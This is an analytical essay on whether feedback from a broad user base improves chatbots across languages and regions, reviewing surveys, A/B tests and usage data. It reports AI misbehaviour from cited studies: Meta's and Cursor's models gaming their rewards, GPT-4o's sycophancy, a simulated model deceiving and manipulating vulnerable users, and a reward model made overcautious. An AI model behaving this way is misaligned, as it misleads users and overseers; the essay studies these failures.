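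Having diverse users is not enough to reveal their different preferences if a product shows everyone similar answers. An ordinary chatbot usually shows only one answer. If a user gives a thumbs-down to a secular condolence, the developer can't tell that the user wanted a prayer unless the user says so. Wide release can expose missing answers like this, but only if users explain what they wanted and the developer reads their explanations instead of relying on thumbs ratings or choices between near-identical answers.

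### Differences between countries and within them

Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well on questions about God, abortion or national pride. Zhang and colleagues found that the same dimensions hardly separated the five countries on everyday requests, while opinions within each country varied. A developer who gave India one default style and France another would leave most of this disagreement unresolved.

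Language is an unreliable guide to the values people want from a model. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English, although the survey gives little reason to think that Indians as a whole wanted such answers.

The choices that the main analysis left out differ between countries. People chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Choosing at random would produce 25%, so respondents in India showed only a mild preference for the default. This may be the study's clearest sign of a regional gap in how well a model suits its users. But Llama wrote the answers in English and translators adapted them, so some of the gap could come from translation. Careless respondents would also pull a country's figure towards 25%.

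People similarly disagree about offensive language both within and between regions. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate how offensive English social media comments were. They grouped the countries into eight regions and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions, and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people in a region and people elsewhere. Raters in sub-Saharan Africa agreed with each other 36% more than with people elsewhere, the largest difference for any region, but their agreement was still very low.

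The researchers chose many of the comments because they had divided earlier raters, so agreement would probably be higher on typical ones. They also grouped participants by their answers to a questionnaire about morality. Agreement within one of the six groups was 0.18, higher than in any region, but in others it was as low as 0.07. For some people, moral outlook may predict what they find offensive better than where they live does.

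Comments about religious, sexual or gender groups produced the most disagreement between regions. For example, most raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries considered a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region and the Chinese-influenced region did not. However, a region's result for a comment could come from as few as three raters, so a single example is weak evidence of what people in that region think.

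Davani and colleagues also let people say that they didn't understand a comment. North Americans did so 6% of the time, compared with 2% for people in sub-Saharan Africa. North Americans are unlikely to have found English comments harder to understand, so people in some places may be more willing to admit confusion. They may also be more willing to complain about a chatbot, in which case a developer who counted complaints would underestimate the problems in places where people complain less.

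Individual judgements can also be unstable. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had people in the United States and India judge the safety of a chatbot's replies in 990 conversations, with 40 people rating each one. On about a quarter of the conversations, the votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly equal. On those conversations, a developer who asked three people, as is common, could get either result and mistake it for a consensus. Nineteen people took part again four months later. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, which may be few given 25 questions per conversation, and one of the 11 did so 3,199 times.

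Ordinary raters can also disagree with the specialists who write a company's safety rules. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 people, all in the United States, rate 350 conversations. In 30% of the conversations, an expert judged the reply unsafe while the crowd's most common verdict was safe. The reverse happened in 4%. A developer who relied on the crowd would therefore have approved many replies that its own specialists considered unsafe. Everyday use would probably produce fewer disagreements, because these conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot.

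Given these findings, a small amount of feedback from one country is hard to interpret. If twelve people in Kenya dislike an answer, the cause could be a national norm, their personal views or careless rating. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but they say separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work. Having many people rate the same answers helps, but ordinary users rarely do so because they ask different things.

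### Changing a developer's written rules

Developers can also use a panel to revise the rules they train a model to follow. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's attempt to do this with its Model Spec. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

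Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree. Three answers were written to cover a range of realistic opinions and the fourth came from GPT-4o, so this partly avoided the problem of similar answers. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

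The 80% figure is an imperfect measure of support for the rules. OpenAI notes that the reasoning model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Its judgments might have matched those of participants even where the written rule was vague.

OpenAI used two methods to look for rule changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and checked whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the researcher's method would be hard to use with many more participants.

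OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt, so the company kept the final say. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, but it didn't adopt proposals to allow tailored political content or erotica. The reviewers weighed risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as mass manipulation, which is a reasonable ground for overruling a panel.

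Public input therefore changed the rules, but the exercise was poorly suited to narrowing gaps between regions. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, so a view common in Kenya and rare elsewhere was unlikely to produce a proposal. The sample was also too small to identify such views reliably, since the 18 countries other than the United States averaged about 37 participants each. OpenAI acknowledges that the disagreements reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and leaves them for future research. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

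### What panels miss

These panels largely leave out the people who might gain most from better models, so they can't show what someone who speaks only Hausa, for example, wants from a chatbot. The Meta survey reached people who don't speak English, but it covered no country in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. PRISM, D3CODE and OpenAI's exercise all required English. So did Community Alignment, which gave its instructions in English and asked for explanations in English even when the conversation was in Hindi.

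Generous pay didn't fully solve the problem of recruitment. Zhang and colleagues offered $28 to $90 an hour, yet 69% of the Indian contributors to Community Alignment were men and about 80% had a degree. The researchers could select a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. Contributors over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Ordinary feedback tools don't offer video calls, so they may lose even more people in this age group.

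Panels also record what people choose, which may differ from what helps them. Kirk and colleagues point out that someone may prefer a chatbot that seems human despite evidence that this can be harmful, or want one that takes their side in a political argument. The qualities PRISM participants called important before the conversations were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. In the Meta survey, people judged answers to requests someone else had written, so they had little at stake. A person who needs advice about a sick child might choose differently, but might still prefer a confident answer without knowing it is wrong.

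Finding out what happens when a developer acts on people's choices requires an A/B test of a model trained on that feedback, with separate results for each language or region. Even a perfect record of the choices wouldn't show the effects of acting on them.

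## Live experiments with feedback from chatbot users

Meta trained versions of its Llama model on reactions from people using the Meta AI chatbot, and compared them in a live A/B test (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*).

### Training on heart reactions

People using Meta AI can hold a finger on a reply and add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether people kept using the chatbot. When the share of replies with a heart on someone's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who like a chatbot probably add more hearts and come back more often, so this doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts will keep more users.

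The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of which had a heart, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts in Meta's live tests. The researchers then trained the chatbot on this score and on scores for helpfulness and safety from reward models trained on expert annotators' comparisons. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one.

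Meta randomly assigned each user to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight the heart score had. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weights for helpfulness, safety and hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers on safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
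| Moderate | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval is 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts for the moderate version and 187 to 374 for the aggressive one, so the aggressive version's gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one person may have sent many, so the real uncertainty is larger and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance.

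Helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive version. These percentages are hard to interpret because they compare scores from a reward model, not ratings from users, and the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, the baseline's lead of 0.25 points over the aggressive version means that expert annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

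Users and experts could disagree because users know better what they want, but the heart score was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. Training on it mostly made the chatbot more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The experiment therefore shows that users' reactions can change a chatbot's personality, but it provides little evidence that they can correct its mistakes.

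The training also led to reward hacking. People often send a heart to end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained versions said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish.

But the goodbyes account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If replies with "bye" kept earning hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. Some users may have enjoyed the chatbot more.

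Han and colleagues broke the results down by type of use, but not by language or country, so there could have been a fall among people writing in Hindi despite the 28% rise overall. Even a published breakdown would not have shown reliably whether results rose or fell in less-used languages, because a language with 1% of the prompts would have had only about ten hearts per version.

Developers of coding assistants can measure success more directly, by checking whether users keep the model's edits. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' behaviour and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may partly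 explain the drop in dissatisfied messages. The company's account gives no sample sizes, margins of error or results by language or country.

Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a software tool, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get things done. This is convincing for code, because users notice when an edit never arrives, but less so for flattery, which people may enjoy.

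### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o combined several adjustments, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

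The tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. The company decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

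OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Fortune (2025) reported that users then posted many examples of the model's behaviour on social media. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about wide release. Public ratings probably helped cause the fault, but users' complaints also helped expose it within days. A thumbs-up records only that one person liked one reply at that moment. Users who complained posted what the model had said and explained what was wrong with it, so people it hadn't just flattered could judge the examples for themselves.

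A sycophancy test or more attention to the expert testers might have caught the fault earlier, which weakens this episode as evidence for wide release. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. The evidence against thumbs ratings is also incomplete, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison of the same update with and without the ratings.

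OpenAI wrote in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In its longer account, the company doesn't say whether the flattery was equally bad in every language or where the complaints came from. A fault that appeared only in Amharic would probably have produced fewer posts from users, and fewer of OpenAI's staff could have read them.

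Some harm took much longer to surface. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By March 2025, Altman had begun receiving emails from users who said that the chatbot understood them as nobody had before. These sounded like praise, but the chatbot was validating delusions, which shows that people may send glowing feedback about a chatbot that is harming them. The emails came before the April update, so that update can't have caused everything the investigation found.

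### Whether follow-up messages can train a model

Developers can often learn more from a user's next message than from a heart or thumb rating, for instance when the user asks for the labels missing from a chart. Researchers disagree about how useful this implicit feedback is for training.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. One was WildChat, from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats, and the other came from LMArena, the chatbot-voting website. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare and could be misleading, because requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average and some users were praising the model for breaking its safety rules.

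To test whether complaints could improve a model, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write new answers to 20,000 requests and trained two small models on those answers. In one version of the experiment, they gave it both the request and the user's complaint about the original answer, and in the others only the request. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. The table shows the results with requests from WildChat.

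| Training data | Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna 7B, WildBench | Mistral 7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaints into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on short questions and much worse results on long ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model, which would have helped even without feedback. When the requests came from the other collection, using complaints improved only Vicuna's MT-Bench score.

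Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already specific, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. The training method makes this plausible, because it paired each new answer with the original request and left out the user's complaint. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, a model trained this way could start giving vegan recipes to everyone.

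Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the pasta example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. To try to exclude such cases, they kept only complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question, about 48% of those they found. They also argue that earlier studies underestimated the value of feedback because automated judges missed the improvements it produced.

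In a controlled test, a model took answers to difficult questions and inserted an error into each one, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out a crucial step. Other models then tried to improve the answers with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often these models fixed the error.

| Feedback the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
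| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong with it | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A thumbs-down carries about as much information as the feedback in the second row. That feedback helped, but explaining how to fix the error helped about three times as much. The weaker model also benefited more, which is encouraging for languages in which models are weak, although the experiment didn't test any of those languages.

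On 1,000 English-language examples from real conversations, feedback raised the share of complaints that the models resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable than those for the inserted errors. A language model decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint, and its agreement with human checkers (where 1 is perfect) was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the inserted errors.

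The researchers then took the cases where only the revision that used feedback had fixed the problem, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which revision was better. On the real conversations, it chose the corrected answer 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and 54% when Qwen had. Model judges tended to favour changes in style, and they did worst on errors they would have had trouble fixing themselves. If that holds across languages, a developer could act on a Hausa speaker's correction, see no improvement in the automated scores and discard the change.

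In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read follow-up messages in WildChat and rate how satisfied the user was, then trained a reward model on about 186,000 of these ratings. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Liu and colleagues found much more feedback, partly because they counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification.

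Some of the complaints were unjustified because the model had correctly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such cases, or 0.3% of the data. The correction raised how often the reward model scored a justified refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also made the model overcautious. On harmless requests, the model scored a helpful answer above a refusal 72% of the time, down from 97%.

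The study also contains some of the most direct evidence that feedback from a varied public is useful. The researchers compared datasets of the same size, one drawn from ten times as many people as the other. The reward model trained on data from more people was consistently better. However, all the conversations were in English or Chinese, and a larger group of users doesn't necessarily come from more places.

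Training Llama 3.1 8B with Peng and colleagues' reward model raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% for a conventional reward model. Ordinary conversations can therefore provide a useful training signal, at least after heavy filtering. Some of the improvement is due to the language model used to interpret the messages and identify justified complaints.

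These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model fix the answer the user complained about. Peng and colleagues combined many reactions into a general score. Liu and colleagues tested whether training a model on answers rewritten to satisfy one person would make it serve the next person better, which is a harder problem. Their finding that under 3% of answers were refusals is also compatible with WildReward, where a very small number of complaints about refusals had a large effect.

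The main disagreement is over why Liu and colleagues got poor results on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues would attribute them to the judge. Judges should make more mistakes on WildBench because its questions are harder. But training on complaints lowered Mistral's score from 51.7 to 31.8, and I doubt that a judge's bias toward certain styles explains the whole drop. The same judge also rated the models trained on complaints higher on the short questions. Repeating the training with only the complaints that apply to everyone, and having people grade the results, would help settle the disagreement.

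### When a minority rewards bad answers

Training on user feedback can also make a chatbot treat some people much worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users. In one experiment, users told a chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave a thumbs-up to sensible advice, but a susceptible minority gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Descriptions of the users contained clues about which group they were in.

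The researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on these ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice, because this was the best way to get a thumbs-up from both groups.

This failure is hard to see in averages, as are other losses for small groups. If 2% of users were susceptible and the model harmed all of them, someone who read 100 random conversations would still have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests were worse at detecting the harm, because they lacked the cues that trigger it. At the same 2%, the trained model scored no differently from the original model on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

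Safeguards only partly helped. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. In another experiment, the chatbot learned to tell people that it had booked a trip when the booking had failed. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model flagged as harmful, the chatbot stopped making this false claim and instead talked people out of travelling.

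The simulation makes manipulation easier to learn than it might be in practice. The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice, and they didn't test real people. Still, a chatbot can learn to manipulate users without its developer intending it, and real chatbots can pick up clues about their users from earlier messages or saved memories.

A user's language is an even easier clue to detect. If people writing in one language had fewer ways to check medical claims, they might give more thumbs-up to confident wrong answers, and training could make the model more confident and less accurate in that language alone. Nobody has shown that this happens. If it did, the model would be adapting its answers to each group, as in Brodkey and colleagues' method, but with harmful results.

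Later work suggests that the effect of user feedback depends on whether the model can tell which users want what. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to be empathetic, with simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied the share of these users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0% to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

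Before training, the model told 34% of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of users seeking validation. Training without such users didn't change it. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it became more likely to side with both.

The training made the model endorse more of the people who were at fault, and asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this effect. The endorsement rate rose by 11 percentage points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers instead told the model during training what each user wanted, it behaved more like the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of the people who wanted validation, whether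 or not they were at fault, and was stricter with everyone else.

The simulated users spoke Chinese, while the test posts were in English. Cross-lingual transfer can therefore spread faults as well as skills, so what users reward in one language may change the answers people get in another. Zhang and colleagues caution that they haven't tested real users. But their result resembles the GPT-4o episode, in which the model became too agreeable in general, and thumbs ratings likewise don't show what each person privately wanted.

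### Results by language

A short search found no public live experiment that trained a chatbot on user ratings and reported the results by language. The closest match is a test of a customer-support assistant at Airbnb, described in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The test measured the effect of a redesign, not of training on ratings. The old assistant used one model both to decide what to do and to write the reply, and the redesign split these jobs between separate models.

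Airbnb randomly assigned users to the old or new assistant. The table shows how often each assistant offered to connect users to a human agent, and how often it transferred users who asked for one.

| Language | Replies counted, old and new | Offered an agent, old | Offered an agent, new | Transferred on request, old | Transferred on request, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,824 and 7,830 | 9.43% | 2.03% | 5.24% | 2.80% |
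| Spanish | 931 and 1,024 | 9.02% | 1.86% | 4.83% | 3.22% |
| French | 154 and 179 | 9.74% | 2.79% | 6.49% | 2.23% |

Offers of an agent fell by about 7 percentage points in English, Spanish and French. Transfers to an agent also fell in all three languages, but the Spanish and French samples were too small to rule out chance. Over a longer period, with about 139,000 sessions for each assistant, the share of sessions in which people solved their own problem rose by 1.77 percentage points in English and 1.80 in Spanish and French combined.

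The new assistant also replied faster, but its speed improved more in English than in Spanish and French. The time within which 90% of replies arrived fell from 9.43 to 7.34 seconds in English and from 10.08 to 8.25 seconds in Spanish and French, so the gap grew from 0.65 to 0.91 seconds.

Similar results across languages are less surprising here than they would be for ChatGPT, because separate software translates users' messages for the assistant and its replies back. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a change would affect a model that writes in each language itself. It also covered only widely spoken European languages. Zhao and colleagues report that the platform supports 11 languages, but users writing in German, Italian, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Thai or Chinese stayed on an older bot throughout the experiment.

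## Usage records: who sends feedback and in which languages

Amharic speakers can give a developer feedback on its chatbot's Amharic only if they use the chatbot and write to it in Amharic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish figures on who uses AI. These figures provide evidence on the first of the five links between releasing a model and narrowing the gap, and on parts of the next two.

### Whether poorer countries are catching up

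Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. It starts from activity on its own software and adjusts for the devices people own, internet access and population. The first three rows of this table come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The last row comes from IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news article about the next edition.

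| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio of North to South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Use is growing at nearly the same relative pace in both regions, but from very different starting points, so the gap grew by almost three points in about a year while the ratio hardly changed.

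OpenAI is more optimistic. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia since July 2023. An earlier OpenAI study found that adoption was rising more than four times faster in low- and middle-income countries than in wealthier ones, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening*. The same increase is larger in relative terms where adoption started low, so the gap in percentage points could still be widening.

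OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) states that the adoption gap is closing. Its evidence is that some countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania have moved up a ranking by messages per person, but a country can climb a ranking while falling further behind the leaders. The biggest climbers were Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica, where most people speak Spanish, so their rise provides little evidence about low-resource languages.

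Anthropic scores each country by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that use per working-age person matches the world average. In 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. Anthropic found that scores were about 0.7% higher for every 1% of extra income per person, so a country twice as rich as another would typically use Claude about 60% more per person. Anthropic (2026) saw no sign that low-use countries were catching up between August and November 2025. For its March report, Anthropic added up every country's use per person, and the top 20 countries' share of that total had risen from 45% to 48%.

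These rates matter for fairness of access, but the amount of feedback depends on the total number of users. Microsoft's averages imply that about four in five working-age people live in the Global South, and so do roughly seven in ten AI users. India has a low score per person but provided 5.8% of all Claude use in November 2025, which Anthropic says was second only to the United States. Developers therefore have plenty of users in poorer countries, but those users can show them how well a model works in Hindi or Hausa only if they write in those languages.

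### Which languages people write in

OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these languages. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in share since July 2023.

The public collections that researchers use to study feedback are older and contain more English. English accounts for a little over half of WildChat and more than three-quarters of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from the website that became LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes about 240,000 votes from that website, of which 77% were in English and 5% in Chinese. No other language reached 2%, so each of the others had fewer than 4,800 votes, spread over dozens of models.

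These collections attracted people who wanted to compare models or get free access, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary users do. Daepp and Slaughter's *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) instead uses records from Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They sampled up to 250 people per country and up to 20 conversations per person, for a total of 686,722 conversations from 227 countries and territories. Software identified the language of each conversation.

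In Europe and the Americas, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was generally smaller than the share of the population that knows English, but in Africa, Asia and Oceania it was larger. The researchers compared each language's use with the average score of 15 models on an exam translated into that language. Languages with average scores below about 65% were rare, often less than a hundredth as common as English. Above that level, use tended to rise with the score. African languages, which averaged 41%, were almost absent.

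This is the best available evidence that people switch to English when a chatbot handles their own language badly, but it isn't proof. The first people to try a new chatbot are often students and professionals, who are more likely than their neighbours to know English. They might have written in English even if Copilot had been excellent in Yoruba. The population estimates of English ability are also rough, as the researchers acknowledge.

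The pattern has probably changed since 2024, at least for larger languages. People rarely used Arabic with Copilot then, but two years later it was one of the three leading languages on ChatGPT after English. The two products have different users, and Daepp and Slaughter's sample gives small countries extra weight, so this comparison can't show how much Arabic use grew.

People may also use AI more in a language because models already work well in it. Microsoft reports that AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Use has also grown quickly in Japan. On a general-knowledge exam, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, while GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. If better models attract more speakers, a language can have both good performance and plenty of feedback even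 if the feedback didn't improve the models. New image tools and government policies may have attracted some of these users too. Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of improved models as a natural experiment, which would help separate these causes.

The failures people encounter also depend on what they ask about. In two-thirds of the countries in the Copilot study, schoolwork was the most common use, and it was more common in poorer countries. Anthropic likewise found that coursework made up the largest share of Claude use in the countries with the lowest income per person. Feedback from these countries may therefore help developers fix algebra mistakes long before it reveals bad advice about local clinics.

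### How much feedback a small language produces

A hypothetical example shows how little feedback a smaller language can produce. Suppose people send a chatbot 100 million messages a day, 45% of them in English and 0.05% in a smaller language. They react to 0.1% of its replies, about the rate at which Meta AI users sent hearts. Meta trained its reward model on 100,000 replies with a heart, so the table uses that number as a target.

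| Measure | English | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 45,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Reactions a day | 45,000 | 50 |
| Time to collect 100,000 reactions | 2.2 days | 5.5 years |
| Reactions to a fault in 1 of every 10,000 replies | 4.5 a day | 1 every 200 days |

Collecting the reactions would take five and a half years, and by then most of them would concern models the company had long since replaced. If half of the language's speakers wrote in English instead, it would take 11 years.

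A developer can find common faults with far fewer than 100,000 reactions. One employee who speaks the language could read all 50 in a morning and would soon notice if the chatbot often answered in the wrong language. Wide release can therefore expose frequent failures in a small language even when it supplies too little data to train on. Rare failures are harder to find this way, as the last row shows.

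The largest products also have more users than this example assumes. OpenAI counts at least a million active users in Burmese. If a million people each sent two messages a day and reacted at the same rate, OpenAI would collect 100,000 reactions in 50 days. Collecting that many would still take years for a smaller company, or in a language with a hundredth as many users.

Implicit feedback accumulates faster than explicit feedback. In the sample of WildChat messages that Peng and colleagues examined, about 18% of follow-up messages expressed an opinion of the previous answer. At that rate, if half of the 50,000 daily messages were follow-ups, they would contain about 4,500 opinions a day, and collecting 100,000 would take about 22 days.

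However, the developer has to recognise them. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on conversations they had labelled by hand. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. At that detection rate, the 22 days would become about two months. Newer models should do better, but they may still miss more complaints in languages they understand poorly.

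Recruiting paid speakers is faster still. A hundred of them, each judging 50 answers a day, would produce 100,000 judgements in 20 days. The developer could also choose the questions, so that the judgements covered medicine and local services as well as schoolwork.

### Why some speakers send little or no feedback

Lack of internet access keeps many people from using chatbots. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), which describes Microsoft's method, estimates that 12% of working-age Zambians used AI, but 34% of those with internet access did. In Pakistan, the figures were 10% and 33%. Across 15 countries where few people are online, an average of 23% of people with internet access used AI, slightly above the 20% average elsewhere. People in poor countries don't seem to lack interest in AI. But those with internet access are often richer and better educated than their neighbours, so their feedback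 may not represent everyone who speaks their language.

Language appears to be a further barrier. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) found that 9.9% of people used AI in countries whose dominant language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Much of that difference comes from poverty and poor infrastructure. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers estimated that use in these countries was 2.1 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, or about a fifth of its current level.

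The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 38%. It wasn't significantly different from zero under two of the four statistical methods the researchers tried. They also had to assign each country a single dominant language, using GPT-5 to read the CIA World Factbook. The Democratic Republic of Congo counts as high-resource, presumably because French is its official language, while Côte d'Ivoire, where French is also official, counts as low-resource. Mistakes like these usually make a real difference look smaller, and the effect was similar or larger when the researchers classified countries in other ways. They found no significant change in the gap from 2024 to 2025.

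Some of these missing users may have tried a chatbot and left. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) argues that someone who asks for an email in Tamil and gets a muddled draft in English may decide that AI is more trouble than it's worth. Theories of retention assume this behaviour, but the article doesn't measure it. The Copilot study can't measure it either, because Daepp and Slaughter excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations. Developers could check from their existing records by comparing how many new users return in each language.

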